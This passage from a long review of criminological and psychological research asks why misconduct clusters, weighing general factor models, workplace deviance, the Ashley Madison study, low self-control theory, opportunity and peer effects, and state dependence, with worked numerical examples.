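*Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (2019) tested this inference with simulated data, for which the true structure is known. As Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Model fit is a fallible indicator of model quality in quantitative psychopathology*, the correlated factors model tended to have better fit statistics when it was exactly right. The simulation then added small complications that neither model included, of the kind real data would almost certainly contain. With these added, the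 bifactor model fit better, even though the correlated factors model was still closer to the truth.

Bader and Moshagen replied that the statistics had worked correctly, because they had picked the model closest to the data. Greene and colleagues accept the calculation but not the conclusion, because a very flexible model can fit noise as well as real patterns. The usual penalties depend on how many adjustable numbers a model has, not how flexibly those numbers work together. Krueger, who did much to develop the externalizing model, is a coauthor of their paper. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues make the same objection more strongly, arguing that a bifactor model can fit even implausible patterns of data.

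The meaning of a general factor can also change with small modeling choices. Some psychologists propose a factor called *p* that underlies all mental disorders, not just externalizing ones. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* fitted several models to the same data. When the specific factors had to be uncorrelated, externalizing symptoms had an average loading of 0.34 on *p*. Letting the specific factors correlate raised that average to 0.52 and lowered the loadings of internalizing symptoms. Greene and colleagues describe another test, in which researchers dropped one of 15 measures at a time and found that the resulting general factors matched one another poorly.

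*Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology* (Waldman et al., 2023) proposes criteria other than fit for choosing between models. Ehteshami and Waldman asked, for example, whether the loadings within each factor were large, precise and similar. The usual fit statistics generally favored their bifactor models, but these other criteria strongly favored correlated-factors models.

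A stable general factor need not be a single cause. For example, misconduct could have three unrelated causes: impulsiveness, callousness and lawbreaking friends. Suppose theft depends equally on impulsiveness and lawbreaking friends, fighting depends equally on impulsiveness and callousness, drug dealing depends equally on callousness and lawbreaking friends, and nothing else affects these behaviors. Any two behaviors would then have one cause in common, and every correlation would be 0.5. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on each behavior would fit these correlations perfectly, even though none of the causes affects all three behaviors.

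Evidence beyond the correlations among externalizing problems is more informative. Krueger and South describe a study that followed twins from age 17 to 24. The general factor largely accounted for both the changes with age and the differences between men and women in antisocial behavior and in alcohol, nicotine and drug dependence. People who score higher on the general factor also tend to have a smaller electrical response in the brain about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, and genes that affect both can explain this link. These findings make it more likely that externalizing problems share real influences, but not necessarily just one, since many genes and several traits could produce the same results.

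### Misconduct at work

Researchers who study employees usually call misconduct "workplace deviance" or "counterproductive work behavior". Both terms cover voluntary acts that break an organization's important norms and threaten the organization or the people in it. In 1995, Sandra Robinson and Rebecca Bennett divided such acts by their target. Organizational deviance harms the employer and includes stealing supplies, padding an expense claim and working slowly on purpose. Interpersonal deviance harms people at work and includes insulting a colleague and playing a cruel prank.

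If the same general tendency leads employees to cheat the company and to mistreat their colleagues, those who do one should also tend to do the other. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Christopher Berry, Deniz Ones and Paul Sackett estimated a correlation of 0.62 between the two behaviors, after correcting for measurement error. If a single factor affected both equally, each would have a loading of 0.79 on it, and the factor would account for 62 percent of the variation in each.

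Interpersonal and organizational deviance correlate at 0.62, but the differences between them seem to be more than noise. Interpersonal deviance was more closely related to low agreeableness, and organizational deviance to low conscientiousness. This resembles the division between antagonism and disinhibition in HiTOP, although the personality measures are not the same. The correlation may also be too high, because many studies ask employees to report both kinds of misconduct in one questionnaire, and unusually candid people will admit more of both.

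Workplace misconduct can also be divided in ways other than by target. In *The Structure of Counterproductive Work Behavior*, Marcus, Taylor and colleagues (2016) used a meta-analysis and new data to compare models with one general factor, models with two, five or eleven factors, and combinations of these. The combined models matter because misconduct can have both a general factor and eleven narrow ones.

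Marcus and colleagues also considered two ways to interpret an overall misconduct score. In a reflective model, an underlying tendency produces the separate acts, so the acts should correlate. In a formative model, the score is the sum of the acts, as a household's spending is the sum of its bills. The total can be useful even if the rent and food bills don't correlate. A company can use a formative score to estimate how much misconduct costs it, but only a reflective model gives it a reason to suspect that an employee who pads his expenses also bullies people.

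### Private affairs and professional misconduct

In *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) tested whether people who misbehave at work also do so elsewhere, which workplace surveys cannot show. They used records from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people who want affairs. Hackers released the records in 2015, including data on about 36 million accounts. The researchers matched names, addresses and emails in these records to professionals with and without a history of misconduct.

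They compared 960 male Chicago police officers who had at least one upheld complaint or at least five complaints in total with officers of similar age and experience in the same districts. The comparison officers had no upheld complaints and at most one complaint in total. They also compared male financial advisors who had a record of misconduct with advisors at the same firms in the same counties who had clean records. The third group was people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had sued over fraud, insider trading and similar offenses.

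| Group with misconduct | Comparison group | Any account: misconduct | Any account: comparison | Paid account: misconduct | Paid account: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | Other officers | 7.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisors | Other advisors | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| SEC defendants | Financial advisors | 8.3% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| SEC defendants | Chief executives and finance chiefs | 8.4% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% |

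In every comparison, people with a record of misconduct were about two to three times as likely to have an account. Among police officers, the gap was widest for those with at least ten complaints. The gap remained when the researchers left out complaints about domestic abuse and other off-duty behavior. This check matters because an affair might lead to a violent argument at home, and then to a complaint unrelated to the officer's work.

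The fourth test covered large public companies, 5.6 percent of which faced a shareholder class action or had misstated their accounts in an average year. The chance was 5.6 percentage points higher, or about double, if the chief executive or finance chief had paid to use the site. Use of the site by other senior executives was unrelated to such problems, which counts against the idea that a loose company culture explains both. But only 95 of these chief executives and finance chiefs had paid accounts, and a lawsuit is not proof of fraud.

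These results are good evidence that misconduct clusters across very different areas of life, but the clustering is weak. In the matched groups of police officers, having an account and having a record of misconduct correlate at about 0.09. So few officers had accounts that the correlation could not have exceeded 0.23, but 0.09 is modest even relative to that limit. About 93 percent of the officers with a record of misconduct had no known account.

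Most affairs also don't involve the site. Griffin and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40 percent of men have an affair at some point, so many of the men in the comparison groups had probably been unfaithful without using it. This would weaken the measured link between infidelity and misconduct. But paying a website to arrange an affair takes planning and deceit, so it may be a better indicator of a person's honesty than an affair that begins by chance.

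Past misconduct in the same job predicts new misconduct better than an account on the site does. Earlier research found that financial advisors with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as others to commit new misconduct, while those with an account on the site had about twice the odds of misconduct. Among advisors with no misconduct before 2015, however, those with a paid account had 3.2 times the odds. An employer who knows of no earlier misconduct could therefore learn something from an advisor's private life, but not nearly enough to identify who will cheat clients.

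Griffin and colleagues see their findings as evidence against the view that ethics depend mostly on the situation. The link they found is real, but too weak to settle how much situations matter. They also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out other explanations for the company data, such as unethical companies choosing unethical leaders.

### How far each factor reaches

The workplace factor could account for 62 percent of the variation in each kind of deviance, compared with an average of about 50 percent for the externalizing factor, but this difference does not show that the workplace factor is stronger. The workplace figure applies to broad categories after a correction for error, whereas the externalizing figure applies to 23 narrower scales. Broad categories nearly always look more closely related, because combining many acts averages out what is peculiar to each one. In the invented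 example of six behaviors, fighting and theft correlate at 0.49, but the aggression and dishonesty factors behind them correlate at 0.66.

The externalizing factor also covers a much wider range of settings. It links aggression, theft, drug problems and impulsive personality traits, whether they appear at home, at work or in the street. The workplace factor links acts in a single setting, and something about that setting could explain why they occur together. An employee who resents an unfair manager might steal from the company, work slowly and insult his colleagues while treating everyone else well. A factor that arose this way would cover many kinds of misconduct but would be a poor guide to the employee's behavior outside work.

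Hiring keeps many people with convictions out of trusted jobs, so surveys of employees include fewer highly disinhibited people than surveys of the general population. This narrower range tends to lower correlations among employees, so the general tendency behind workplace misconduct could be broader than workplace surveys suggest. The Ashley Madison results also suggest a broader tendency, because job resentment alone would not easily explain why officers with many complaints were also more likely to seek affairs.

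## Low self-control as a single cause

If one broad tendency helps to produce theft, fights, drug problems and cheating at work, the best-known candidate is low self-control. In *A General Theory of Crime*, the American criminologists Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990) argued that a lack of self-control is the common element in all crime.

### From quick rewards to many crimes

The argument starts with crimes rather than criminals. Most crimes bring an immediate and obvious benefit and require no special skill. A shoplifter has the goods within seconds, and a man who punches someone ends the dispute at once. The harmful consequences for the offender come later. Hirschi and Gottfredson (2018) note in *The Generality of Deviance* that these can come from the act itself, as when drugs damage a user's health; from other people, as when a wife discovers an affair; or from the state, as when a court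 punishes a robber.

People differ in how much these later consequences influence them. Someone with high self-control tends to avoid acts whose long-term harm outweighs their immediate benefits, even when nobody is watching. He doesn't speed on an empty mountain road, because a crash would still hurt him. Someone with low self-control is influenced much more by the immediate pleasure than by the later consequences.

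Gottfredson and Hirschi trace differences in self-control mainly to upbringing. Children learn to consider consequences when their parents watch them, notice misbehavior and punish it. On this theory, the differences form by about age 8 to 10 and then last. Everyone may become more restrained with age, but the most reckless boy in a class of ten-year-olds should still be among the most reckless of those classmates at 40.

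Low self-control should also affect behavior that is not criminal. Smoking, heavy drinking and reckless driving also offer immediate rewards but can cause harm later, so people who commit crimes should do more of these things and have more accidents.

The theory predicts versatility because low self-control is not a desire for any particular thing. Someone who gives little thought to next month has no more reason to steal than to fight or take drugs. What he does depends on his opportunities, such as an unlocked car or a friend with drugs to share. The theory therefore relies on opportunity to explain which crime a person commits and when. Opportunity could also explain why offenders repeat the same type of crime somewhat more often than would be expected by chance, since someone who lives beside a shopping center, for instance, has many chances to shoplift.

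Hirschi and Gottfredson chose self-control partly by working backward from the versatility of offenders. They rejected aggressiveness because many of the acts offenders commit are passive or furtive. They also rejected a failure to absorb society's norms, because a person might absorb the norm against violence but not the one against theft, which would produce specialists. Versatility therefore supports the theory less than it would if they had predicted it in advance. A better test is whether people who score low on a measure of self-control offend more.

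### How strong the link is

In *Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime*, Pratt and Cullen (2000) combined 21 studies with 49,727 participants. The average correlation between low self-control and crime or similar behavior was between 0.26 and 0.28. In *It's Time*, Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley (2017) combined 99 studies from the following decade and found higher average correlations of 0.415 in cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time, and 0.345 in longitudinal studies, which measure self-control first and deviance later.

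Much of the increase probably comes from a correction for measurement error. Given the typical quality of the measures in the cross-sectional studies, the correction would raise a raw correlation of about 0.32 to 0.415. Vazsonyi and colleagues describe their averages as upper limits.

The correlation of 0.415 means that self-control and deviance share 17 percent of their variation. If both measures followed bell curves, 64 percent of the less self-controlled half of the population would be in the more deviant half, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The shared variation is 12 percent for the longitudinal figure and about 7 percent for Pratt and Cullen's. Engel (2012) analyzed 717 results from 102 publications and also concluded that the evidence strongly supports the theory but that the effect is relatively small.

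Gottfredson and Hirschi expected the effect of low self-control to be the same in cross-sectional and longitudinal studies, because a lasting trait should predict next year's offenses as well as this year's. Pratt and Cullen found a weaker effect in longitudinal studies. In the 2017 analysis, the average correlation was 0.415 in cross-sectional studies and 0.345 in longitudinal ones. This difference was not statistically significant when the researchers allowed the true correlation to vary between studies, as it clearly did. But there were only 19 longitudinal results, and their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.43, so the analysis can't rule out a real difference.

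A single cause should also predict different kinds of misconduct about equally well. The average correlation with low self-control was 0.43 for physical violence, 0.41 for dishonesty in studies or at work, 0.37 for substance use and 0.31 for theft. These correlations are similar enough to suggest a general influence, although theft seems less closely related to self-control than violence does.

The correlations between self-control and these behaviors are also too low to explain most of the clustering. If self-control were the only link between substance use and theft, the correlation between the two would be the product of their correlations with self-control, 0.37 × 0.31, or 0.11. For violence and theft it would be 0.13. Correlations among problem behaviors are often much higher, such as the 0.35 to 0.57 found among Colorado boys in 1985. Self-control may explain more if the questionnaires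 measure it poorly.

*The Structural Similarity of Processes Generating Criminal and Analogous Behaviors* used data on 369 males from the Cambridge Study to test whether low self-control explains why crimes and similar acts go together. The researchers measured self-control at ages 8 and 9 and compared it with crimes and with acts such as smoking, gambling and loitering in adolescence. The crimes and the other acts were still related after the researchers allowed for self-control. Defenders of the theory replied that it never made self-control the only reason such acts go together. That is a fair defense, but it means accepting that self-control does not fully explain the clustering.

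Other causes of crime also remain after researchers take self-control into account. Pratt and Cullen found continuing support for social learning theory, which holds that people learn crime from others, whereas Hirschi and Gottfredson deny that crime has to be learned. In the Dunedin cohort, Wright and colleagues (1999) found that social influences on crime weakened but did not disappear when they controlled for earlier self-control.

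### The charge of circularity

Some critics say that the theory is true by definition. If crimes are acts whose later harm to the offender outweighs their benefits, then people who commit them must ignore later harm to themselves. Hirschi and Gottfredson list this objection, but their general answer to critics, that a theory should be judged against its rivals, does not address it. A better reply is that the definition does not settle whether the same people commit different crimes or whether impulsive children become adult offenders, so either claim could have turned out to be false.

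The problem is more serious when researchers measure self-control by what people do, as Gottfredson and Hirschi prefer. Suppose a researcher scores teenagers as low in self-control because they drink and skip school, and then finds that they also steal. She has shown that drinking, truancy and theft cluster, but calling the cluster "low self-control" does not explain it.

Measuring self-control with questions about attitudes reduces the risk of counting deviant acts twice. The most widely used scale, which Harold Grasmick and his colleagues published in 1993, covers traits such as impulsivity, risk seeking and temper. Pratt and Cullen found that attitude scales and behavioral measures predicted crime about equally well, so the link between low self-control and crime does not depend on double counting. Vazsonyi and colleagues also left out studies of personality disorders, because clinicians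 often diagnose these from deviant behavior.

Measuring self-control years before the offenses helps test whether it causes them only if the early measure leaves out misbehavior. A boy's fights at 8 may predict his fights at 15 for many reasons, and calling the early fights "low self-control" does not show which reason is right.

### Whether self-control lasts

The theory allows people's self-control to change, as long as their ranking relative to one another stays roughly the same. Vazsonyi and colleagues describe a study that followed over 1,000 children from preschool to fifth grade and found that their self-control improved while their ranking stayed much the same. But another study, which measured self-control five times between the ages of 10 and 25, found that it was unstable, even though the theory says differences between people should be settled by then.

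Training can also improve self-control. In 2016, Piquero and colleagues combined 36 randomized trials of early self-control programs and found an average effect of 0.32, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews anti-crime programs. If this is in standard deviations, as is usual, the average child in a program had better self-control afterward than about 63 percent of the children outside it. Improvement in young children fits the theory, in which upbringing matters in the first decade of life. Vazsonyi and colleagues conclude from this research that self-control can also change in adolescence, which fits the theory less well.

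Misconduct may weaken self-control. *Bidirectional associations between self-regulation and deviance from adolescence to adulthood* followed 772 people from ages 10–12 to age 30. In adolescence, deviance mainly predicted later problems with self-regulation rather than the reverse. Self-regulation predicted later deviance only at two points in adulthood. The statistical model separated each person's fluctuations from their long-term average, whereas Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory is mostly about differences in that average between people. The results therefore challenge the theory's account of change more than its claim that people with less self-control offend more.

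### Crimes that take patience

Some crimes require planning and delay. Hirschi and Gottfredson argue that low self-control leads people to satisfy passing desires rather than persist in a course of action. They accept that their theory is inconsistent with the idea of a career criminal who lives off well-planned crimes for years, or of organized crime as a lasting and highly profitable business. They also deny that white-collar crime needs its own explanation.

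Low self-control may explain most crime. In the 2017 meta-analysis, it was related even to academic and workplace dishonesty, and copying an exam answer or padding an expense claim takes little planning. But price fixing requires competitors to make an agreement and keep to it. Low self-control should make this harder, so it is a poor explanation for successful price fixing. If such cases are rare, the theory can still account for ordinary crime, but not for all crime.

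### Callousness as a separate influence

Other traits also predict harmful behavior among people with equal self-control. In *Dark Triad Psychopathy Outperforms Self-Control in Predicting Antisocial Outcomes*, Pechorro, Curtis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 567 Portuguese teenagers about self-control, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative outlook). They also asked about delinquency, conduct disorder symptoms, deliberate aggression and the seriousness of any crimes.

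Among teenagers with the same scores on the other traits, those who scored one standard deviation higher on psychopathy scored 0.40 to 0.54 standard deviations higher on each outcome. For low self-control, the difference was only 0.15 to 0.21. Pechorro and colleagues conclude that disinhibition is central to delinquency. But the psychopathy questions they quote are about callousness and lack of concern for morality, not impulsiveness, so their results seem to be better evidence for the importance of callousness than of disinhibition.

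The size of the gap is uncertain. The teenagers reported everything at one time, and the traits were closely related, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. In one, low self-control was associated with more forms of delinquency than psychopathy was, while in another the three darker traits together predicted violent delinquency better than self-control did.

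Self-control scales may measure more than restraint. In *Self-control in criminology*, Levander and Torstensson Levander (2024) analyzed answers from 411 eighteen-year-olds in Malmö, Sweden, to Grasmick's questions and others about self-regulation. The answers formed four groups, two about aggression and two about problems typical of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Questions about morality formed a fifth. A teenager can therefore get a low self-control score partly because he is aggressive, which may help explain why such scores predict violence better than theft. In *Low self-control and imprudent behavior*, one component of the scale, risk seeking, predicted imprudent behavior better than the whole scale did.

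### Weak restraint and the wish to harm

A person with low self-control wants something ordinary, such as money, excitement or relief from anger, and fails to hold back when getting it will cause harm. This differs from malice, where harm is the goal, and from callousness, where a person may have no wish to hurt anyone but does not treat other people's suffering as a reason to stop.

Weak restraint and a wish to harm can each produce the same clustering. If the reckless men in the invented town were spiteful instead, but just as likely to commit each crime, the correlation between theft and assault would not change. Researchers would need to look at other behavior to tell the two towns apart.

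| Behavior | Effect of weak restraint | Effect of a wish to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting someone in an argument | More likely | More likely |
| Smashing a neighbor's window | More likely | More likely |
| Smoking, or speeding on an empty road | More likely | No more likely |
| Spending a year planning revenge | Less likely | More likely |

Crime clusters with drug use and accidents, which points to weak restraint, because wanting to harm others gives people no reason to damage their own health. Smoking is a less certain example, because *Low self-control and imprudent behavior* found no effect of self-control on it. Pechorro and colleagues also describe a study in which self-control and the three darker traits each helped predict offending, but only self-control independently predicted substance use. We would expect this if callous or manipulative people are more willing to harm others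 but no more inclined to harm themselves.

Callousness and misconduct can also occur separately. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* identified adolescents with lasting conduct problems who were not callous, and others who were callous but had few conduct problems. The second group reported little sensation seeking or pressure from friends, so they may have lacked empathy but had few temptations to misbehave.

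These studies measured callousness and manipulation more directly than any desire to hurt people for its own sake, so they provide little evidence of how often such a desire causes clustering. The difference matters for prevention because teaching a reckless teenager to think ahead should reduce his thefts, fights and accidents, but the same lesson might only make a spiteful teenager more careful about how he hurts people.

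## Opportunity, peers and situation

In self-control theory, a person's character determines how readily he offends, and opportunity helps determine which crimes he commits. Other criminologists give opportunity a larger role. They argue that offenders commit different kinds of crime largely because daily life presents them with different opportunities, and that those opportunities change when they find a job, marry or make new friends.

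### What each crime requires

According to the routine activity approach, which Felson and Clarke (1998) explain in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a theft or an assault requires three things to come together in one place: a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a guardian. A guardian is anyone whose presence would discourage the crime, such as a neighbor who is at home. Crime can therefore increase even if nobody becomes more willing to offend. For example, burglary rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s as electronic goods became lighter and more women took paid jobs, which left more homes empty during the day.

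The rational choice perspective treats crime as a decision made to gain something, though the offender may think only for a moment and consider only the most obvious risks. Legal categories can hide differences in what offenders want. A joyrider wants a fast car, a thief who sells parts may want an older one, and a man who needs to get home takes whichever is easiest to steal, but all three commit car theft.

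One purpose can also lead to several types of offense. A man who needs cash might shoplift, forge a check and sell drugs. Guerette, Stenius and McGloin's study of felons on probation, *Understanding offense specialization and versatility*, had results consistent with this idea. While offenders' needs stayed the same, their next crimes were likely to meet those needs. Some people who look versatile in court records may therefore be consistent in what they want.

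Both approaches imply that each crime has its own opportunities. An attendant at the exit of a parking garage makes it harder to drive away in a stolen car, but does little to protect the bags inside cars on the upper floors. Felson and Clarke apply the same reasoning to whole countries. When they wrote, the United States had many times Britain's homicide rate but lower rates of burglary and car theft. They attribute the higher homicide rate to handguns rather than to a more criminal population, which should have committed more of all three crimes.

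Felson and Clarke also call opportunity a "root cause" because no crime can occur without it. This argument is weak, because something can be necessary for every crime without explaining why some people commit more crimes than others. Better evidence comes from removing opportunities. Felson and Clarke report that when one crime is blocked, evaluations usually find little displacement to other crimes, and never complete displacement. This counts against the idea that offenders have a fixed need to break the law, but not against low self-control, which makes people more likely to give in to temptation without making them look for a substitute.

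### The same man in two settings

Suppose that a man named Carl takes 2 percent of his opportunities to offend, whatever the crime. In the first year he is out of work and spends his days on a busy shopping street and his evenings in crowded bars. In the second year he has a warehouse job and lives with his girlfriend. The table shows his opportunities to commit each crime and the average number of offenses that would result.

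| Crime | First year: chances | First year: offenses | Second year: chances | Second year: offenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 200 | 4 | 400 | 8 |
| Assault | 150 | 3 | 50 | 1 |
| Selling drugs | 150 | 3 | 50 | 1 |
| Total | 500 | 10 | 500 | 10 |

Carl's diversity index falls from 0.66 to 0.34, although his character has not changed. Someone who saw only the second year might conclude that he prefers theft. His index over both years is 0.56, which partly hides his year of specialization.

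Carl is equally willing to commit any crime, but he would commit only thefts if the warehouse provided his only opportunities to offend. Heiler and colleagues note that theories based on lasting traits predict specialization only where external opportunities and incentives stay consistent.

A varied record does not require an unusual character either. A cautious man who takes 0.2 percent of his chances would average one offense in Carl's first setting. If he worked in a nightclub and had ten times as many chances of each kind, he would average ten offenses, as varied as Carl's. Experiments suggest that most people respond to temptation. Felson and Clarke describe American research from the 1920s in which schoolchildren had chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Most were dishonest on some occasions, and only a few resisted every time.

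Opportunity can even produce clustering across people. If the 200 supposedly reckless men in the invented town had the same character as the other 800 but lived where chances to steal and fight were far more common, theft and assault would be just as strongly correlated.

Now suppose that another man, Dean, does prefer theft. He takes 4 percent of his chances to steal but only about 0.7 percent of his chances to commit other offenses. In Carl's first setting, Dean would average eight thefts, one assault and one drug sale, the same as Carl's record in the warehouse year. Nobody could tell from those records which man prefers theft. But if Dean took the warehouse job, he would average 16 thefts, compared with Carl's eight, and less than one other offense. To separate preference from opportunity, researchers need to observe different people in the same setting, or the same people as their settings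 change.

### Work, relationships and drug use

*Local Life Circumstances and Offending Specialization/Versatility* (McGloin, Sullivan and colleagues, 2007) found that the short-term variety of people's offenses depended on both their lasting propensity to offend and changes in their lives, such as employment, marriage, and drug and alcohol use. *On the Relationship between Co-Offending Network Redundancy and Offending Versatility* (McGloin and Piquero, 2010) gives the direction of some of these effects. People specialized more when married or under community supervision, and committed more varied offenses when using drugs or alcohol. The researchers suggest that marriage and supervision limit whom an offender meets, while drug use brings new contacts and new kinds of crime.

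Some of this pattern could arise because people offend less while married, and short records look less varied. The 2007 study used offending frequency as a stand-in for propensity, which should remove part of this bias. But frequent offending adds variety by itself, so this also makes the effect of propensity harder to interpret. People also do not marry at random; a man may marry because he has already begun to live differently.

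After Sullivan and colleagues first found short-term specialization, McGloin, Sullivan and Piquero (2009), in *Aggregating to Versatility?*, tested whether such preferences shift enough to make offenders versatile over time. They applied latent transition analysis to imprisoned felons' self-reported offending. This method sorts people into latent classes in each period and estimates how often they move between classes. The felons tended to favor certain crimes over short periods but also moved between types, which the researchers considered modest support for their idea. The pattern fits Carl's case, but changing tastes could produce the same movement without any change in opportunity.

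The opportunity explanation makes a more distinctive prediction when a change in someone's life should reduce some crimes but increase others. A job in IT, for example, leaves less time for street crime but provides skills and access useful for hacking. Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, tested this with Dutch records from 2000 to 2012. They compared different years in the same suspect's life, which removes the effect of any trait that does not change.

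| Change in circumstances | Odds of cybercrime | Odds of traditional crime |
|---|---|---|
| Living with a partner, rather than alone | 31% lower | 21% lower |
| Living with a partner and child, rather than alone | 46% lower | 19% lower |
| Job outside IT, rather than no job | 10% lower | 7% lower |
| Job in IT, rather than no job | 14% higher | 11% lower |

The IT results go in the predicted directions but are weak evidence. Police had suspected only 870 people of cybercrime, and the true effect of an IT job could plausibly be anything from 30 percent lower odds of cybercrime to 85 percent higher odds. Living with a partner was associated with less cybercrime and less traditional crime, which looks more like a general restraint than a change in opportunities. Police had also suspected 470 of the 870 of traditional crimes, so the cybercrime suspects were not a separate population.

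Family life can nevertheless create opportunities for particular crimes. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues describe one study in which parenthood made child abuse more likely and another in which married men were more likely to commit violent offenses, perhaps because of violence at home.

### Accomplices from separate circles

Young people commit many of their offenses in groups, and different accomplices may offer different opportunities to offend. McGloin and Piquero tested this idea with the court records of 218 young people in Philadelphia who had committed at least two group offenses. They identified each person's accomplices and checked which of them had also offended with each other.

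They measured network density, the share of possible links between people that actually exist. Suppose a boy commits a burglary with one accomplice and a robbery with another, and those two never offend together. Two of the three possible links exist, so the density is 0.67. If all three had offended together, it would be 1. A boy with a dense network keeps meeting the same people, which may limit the crimes that anyone suggests to him.

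Those with denser networks did commit less varied group offenses, even after the researchers allowed for the number of accomplices. But the relationship was weak. The simple correlation was −0.16, so density and variety shared about 2.5 percent of their variation. When the researchers included offenses committed alone, the correlation was only −0.08, and the adjusted result was not statistically significant. This suggests that accomplices mainly affect the crimes they take part in. If they had changed a boy's general character, his solo offenses should have become more varied too.

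Short records could again explain part of the result, because young people with few group offenses tended to have dense networks. The link remained after McGloin and Piquero controlled for the number of group offenses, but a simple control may not remove all the bias.

Older research suggests that a person could become a versatile offender by joining a series of specialized groups. McGloin and Piquero cite a 1996 study by Mark Warr, who found that groups of offenders rarely committed different types of crime together and that versatile offenders moved from group to group. The sociologist Clifford Shaw had described a similar pattern in 1931 in a young man called Sidney, whose offenses changed with his companions.

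### Choosing companions or learning from them

People choose their companions, so similar behavior among friends does not show that they influence one another. A boy who likes fighting may look for friends who fight. Self-control theory suggests that low self-control may lead people both to commit many kinds of crime and to change accomplices often, because they struggle to keep friends. Their varied networks would then not be the cause of their versatility.

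McGloin and Piquero tried to rule this out by controlling for how often people offended and their age at first arrest. The link between network density and varied group offending remained, but both controls are indirect measures of self-control. The networks and the offenses also built up over the same eight years, so the study can't show which came first. McGloin and Piquero think each probably affects the other.

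Warr argued that if friends influence delinquency, they should affect its kind as well as its amount. Thomas (2015), in *Delinquent Peer Influence on Offending Versatility*, tested this in two American samples of 1,390 and 1,848 young people. Those whose friends specialized in violence, theft or substance use were more likely to specialize in the same thing. Peer influence would produce this pattern, but so would young thieves choosing other thieves as friends.

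In *On the Relationship Between Peer Isolation and Offending Specialization*, Thomas (2016) found that adolescents isolated from their peers specialized more than others, and that the variety of their offenses changed after they became isolated or stopped being isolated. The changes over time are more informative because a fixed trait can't easily explain them, although a new problem such as depression might both isolate a teenager and change their offending.

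Institutions for young offenders offer a better test, because inmates don't choose who else is there. Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, used records of over 8,000 young people in 169 Florida facilities to compare those who were in the same facility at different times and so met different inmates. Being held with more people who had committed burglary, petty theft, drug offenses, aggravated assault or serious sexual offenses increased later offending of the same kind, but mainly among those who already had experience of that crime. Damm and Gorinas, in *Prison as a Criminal School*, also found that fellow inmates strengthened Danish prisoners' existing specialties but did not create new ones.

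The strongest evidence that peers affect the type of crime therefore suggests that they encourage specialization. Friends outside prison may have a different effect, because they can suggest a robbery and help commit it that night, whereas fellow inmates mostly pass on skills and contacts to use later. McGloin and Piquero describe a 2002 study by Kevin Conway and Joan McCord in which nonviolent offenders who worked with violent accomplices were likely to turn to violence. This supports the idea that peers broaden the range of crimes a person commits, but those offenders may have chosen violent accomplices because they were already becoming more violent.

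### How much disposition and circumstances explain

If offending mainly reflects a lasting disposition, a man who is more willing to offend than his coworkers should also offend more than other people in the bars he visits. If circumstances matter more, people who enter the same setting should become more alike in how much they offend, whatever they did before. The best test would randomly assign offenders to jobs or neighborhoods and record both their offenses and their opportunities to offend. Without random assignment, a man who seeks out trouble will seem to offend because of his surroundings.

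None of these studies can fully separate the effects of disposition and circumstances on versatility. Studies that compare people with themselves, like the Dutch one, remove lasting differences between people and so can't measure how much those differences matter. The meta-analysis by Vazsonyi and colleagues found that low self-control shared 12 to 17 percent of its variation with deviance, compared with the 2.5 percent that network density shared with varied group offending. The first figure mostly concerns how much people offend and the second how varied their offenses are, so the gap between them does not show that disposition matters more for versatility.

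Opportunity most easily explains clustering within a setting. A crowded bar offers chances to fight, steal and buy drugs. Opportunity is a less convincing explanation when the behaviors have little to do with each other, as with the link between Chicago police officers' complaint records and their accounts on a website for affairs.

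## Whether one kind of misconduct leads to another

A reckless character or a crowded bar can make theft and assault go together without either crime causing the other. The causal claim is that committing one kind of offense makes committing others more likely. Researchers developed the methods for testing this claim mostly while studying a simpler question, which is why people who offended last year are more likely than others to offend this year.

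### Why past offenders offend again

Nagin and Paternoster (2000), in *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, describe two processes that could be responsible. Under population heterogeneity, people differ in a lasting characteristic, such as impulsivity, that forms early and makes some more likely to offend throughout life. The same characteristic may also lead to unemployment, drug addiction and unstable marriages, so these would correlate with crime without causing it.

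Under state dependence, an offense changes the person's life or outlook in ways that make further offenses more likely. A man who steals from his employer may be fired, and then he has less to lose by stealing again. Official labels, such as a criminal record, are one form of state dependence, but it can also occur without police involvement. A boy whose first theft goes unnoticed may learn how easy stealing is.

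Suppose a population of 2,000 people has two equal groups. Each year, people in one group have a 10 percent chance of offending and people in the other have a 50 percent chance, whatever they did before. In the first year, 100 people from the first group and 500 from the second offend. Of these 600 people, 260 (43 percent) offend again the next year. Of the 1,400 who did not offend in the first year, 340 (24 percent) offend in the second. No offense causes another here, so a first-year offense predicts a second only because 83 percent of the first-year offenders belong to the high-risk group, compared with 36 percent of everyone else.

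In a second population, all 2,000 people start with the same 30 percent risk. An offense raises a person's risk for the next year to 43 percent, and a year without one lowers it to 24 percent. Again, 600 people offend in the first year, 260 of them offend in the second, and so do 340 of the others. Two years of records would look the same in both populations. But if the police stopped every offense in the first year, the number of people offending the next year would still be 600 in the first population and only 486 in the second.

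A third year of data helps. The table shows the share of people who would offend in that year.

| Offended in | Lasting differences only | Effect of the previous year only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither year | 19% | 24% |
| First year only | 39% | 24% |
| Second year only | 39% | 43% |
| Both years | 48% | 43% |

If each person's risk of offending is fixed, an old offense is as good evidence as a recent one of which risk group the person belongs to. But if committing an offense has a short-lived effect on that risk, a recent offense predicts further offending much better than an old one.

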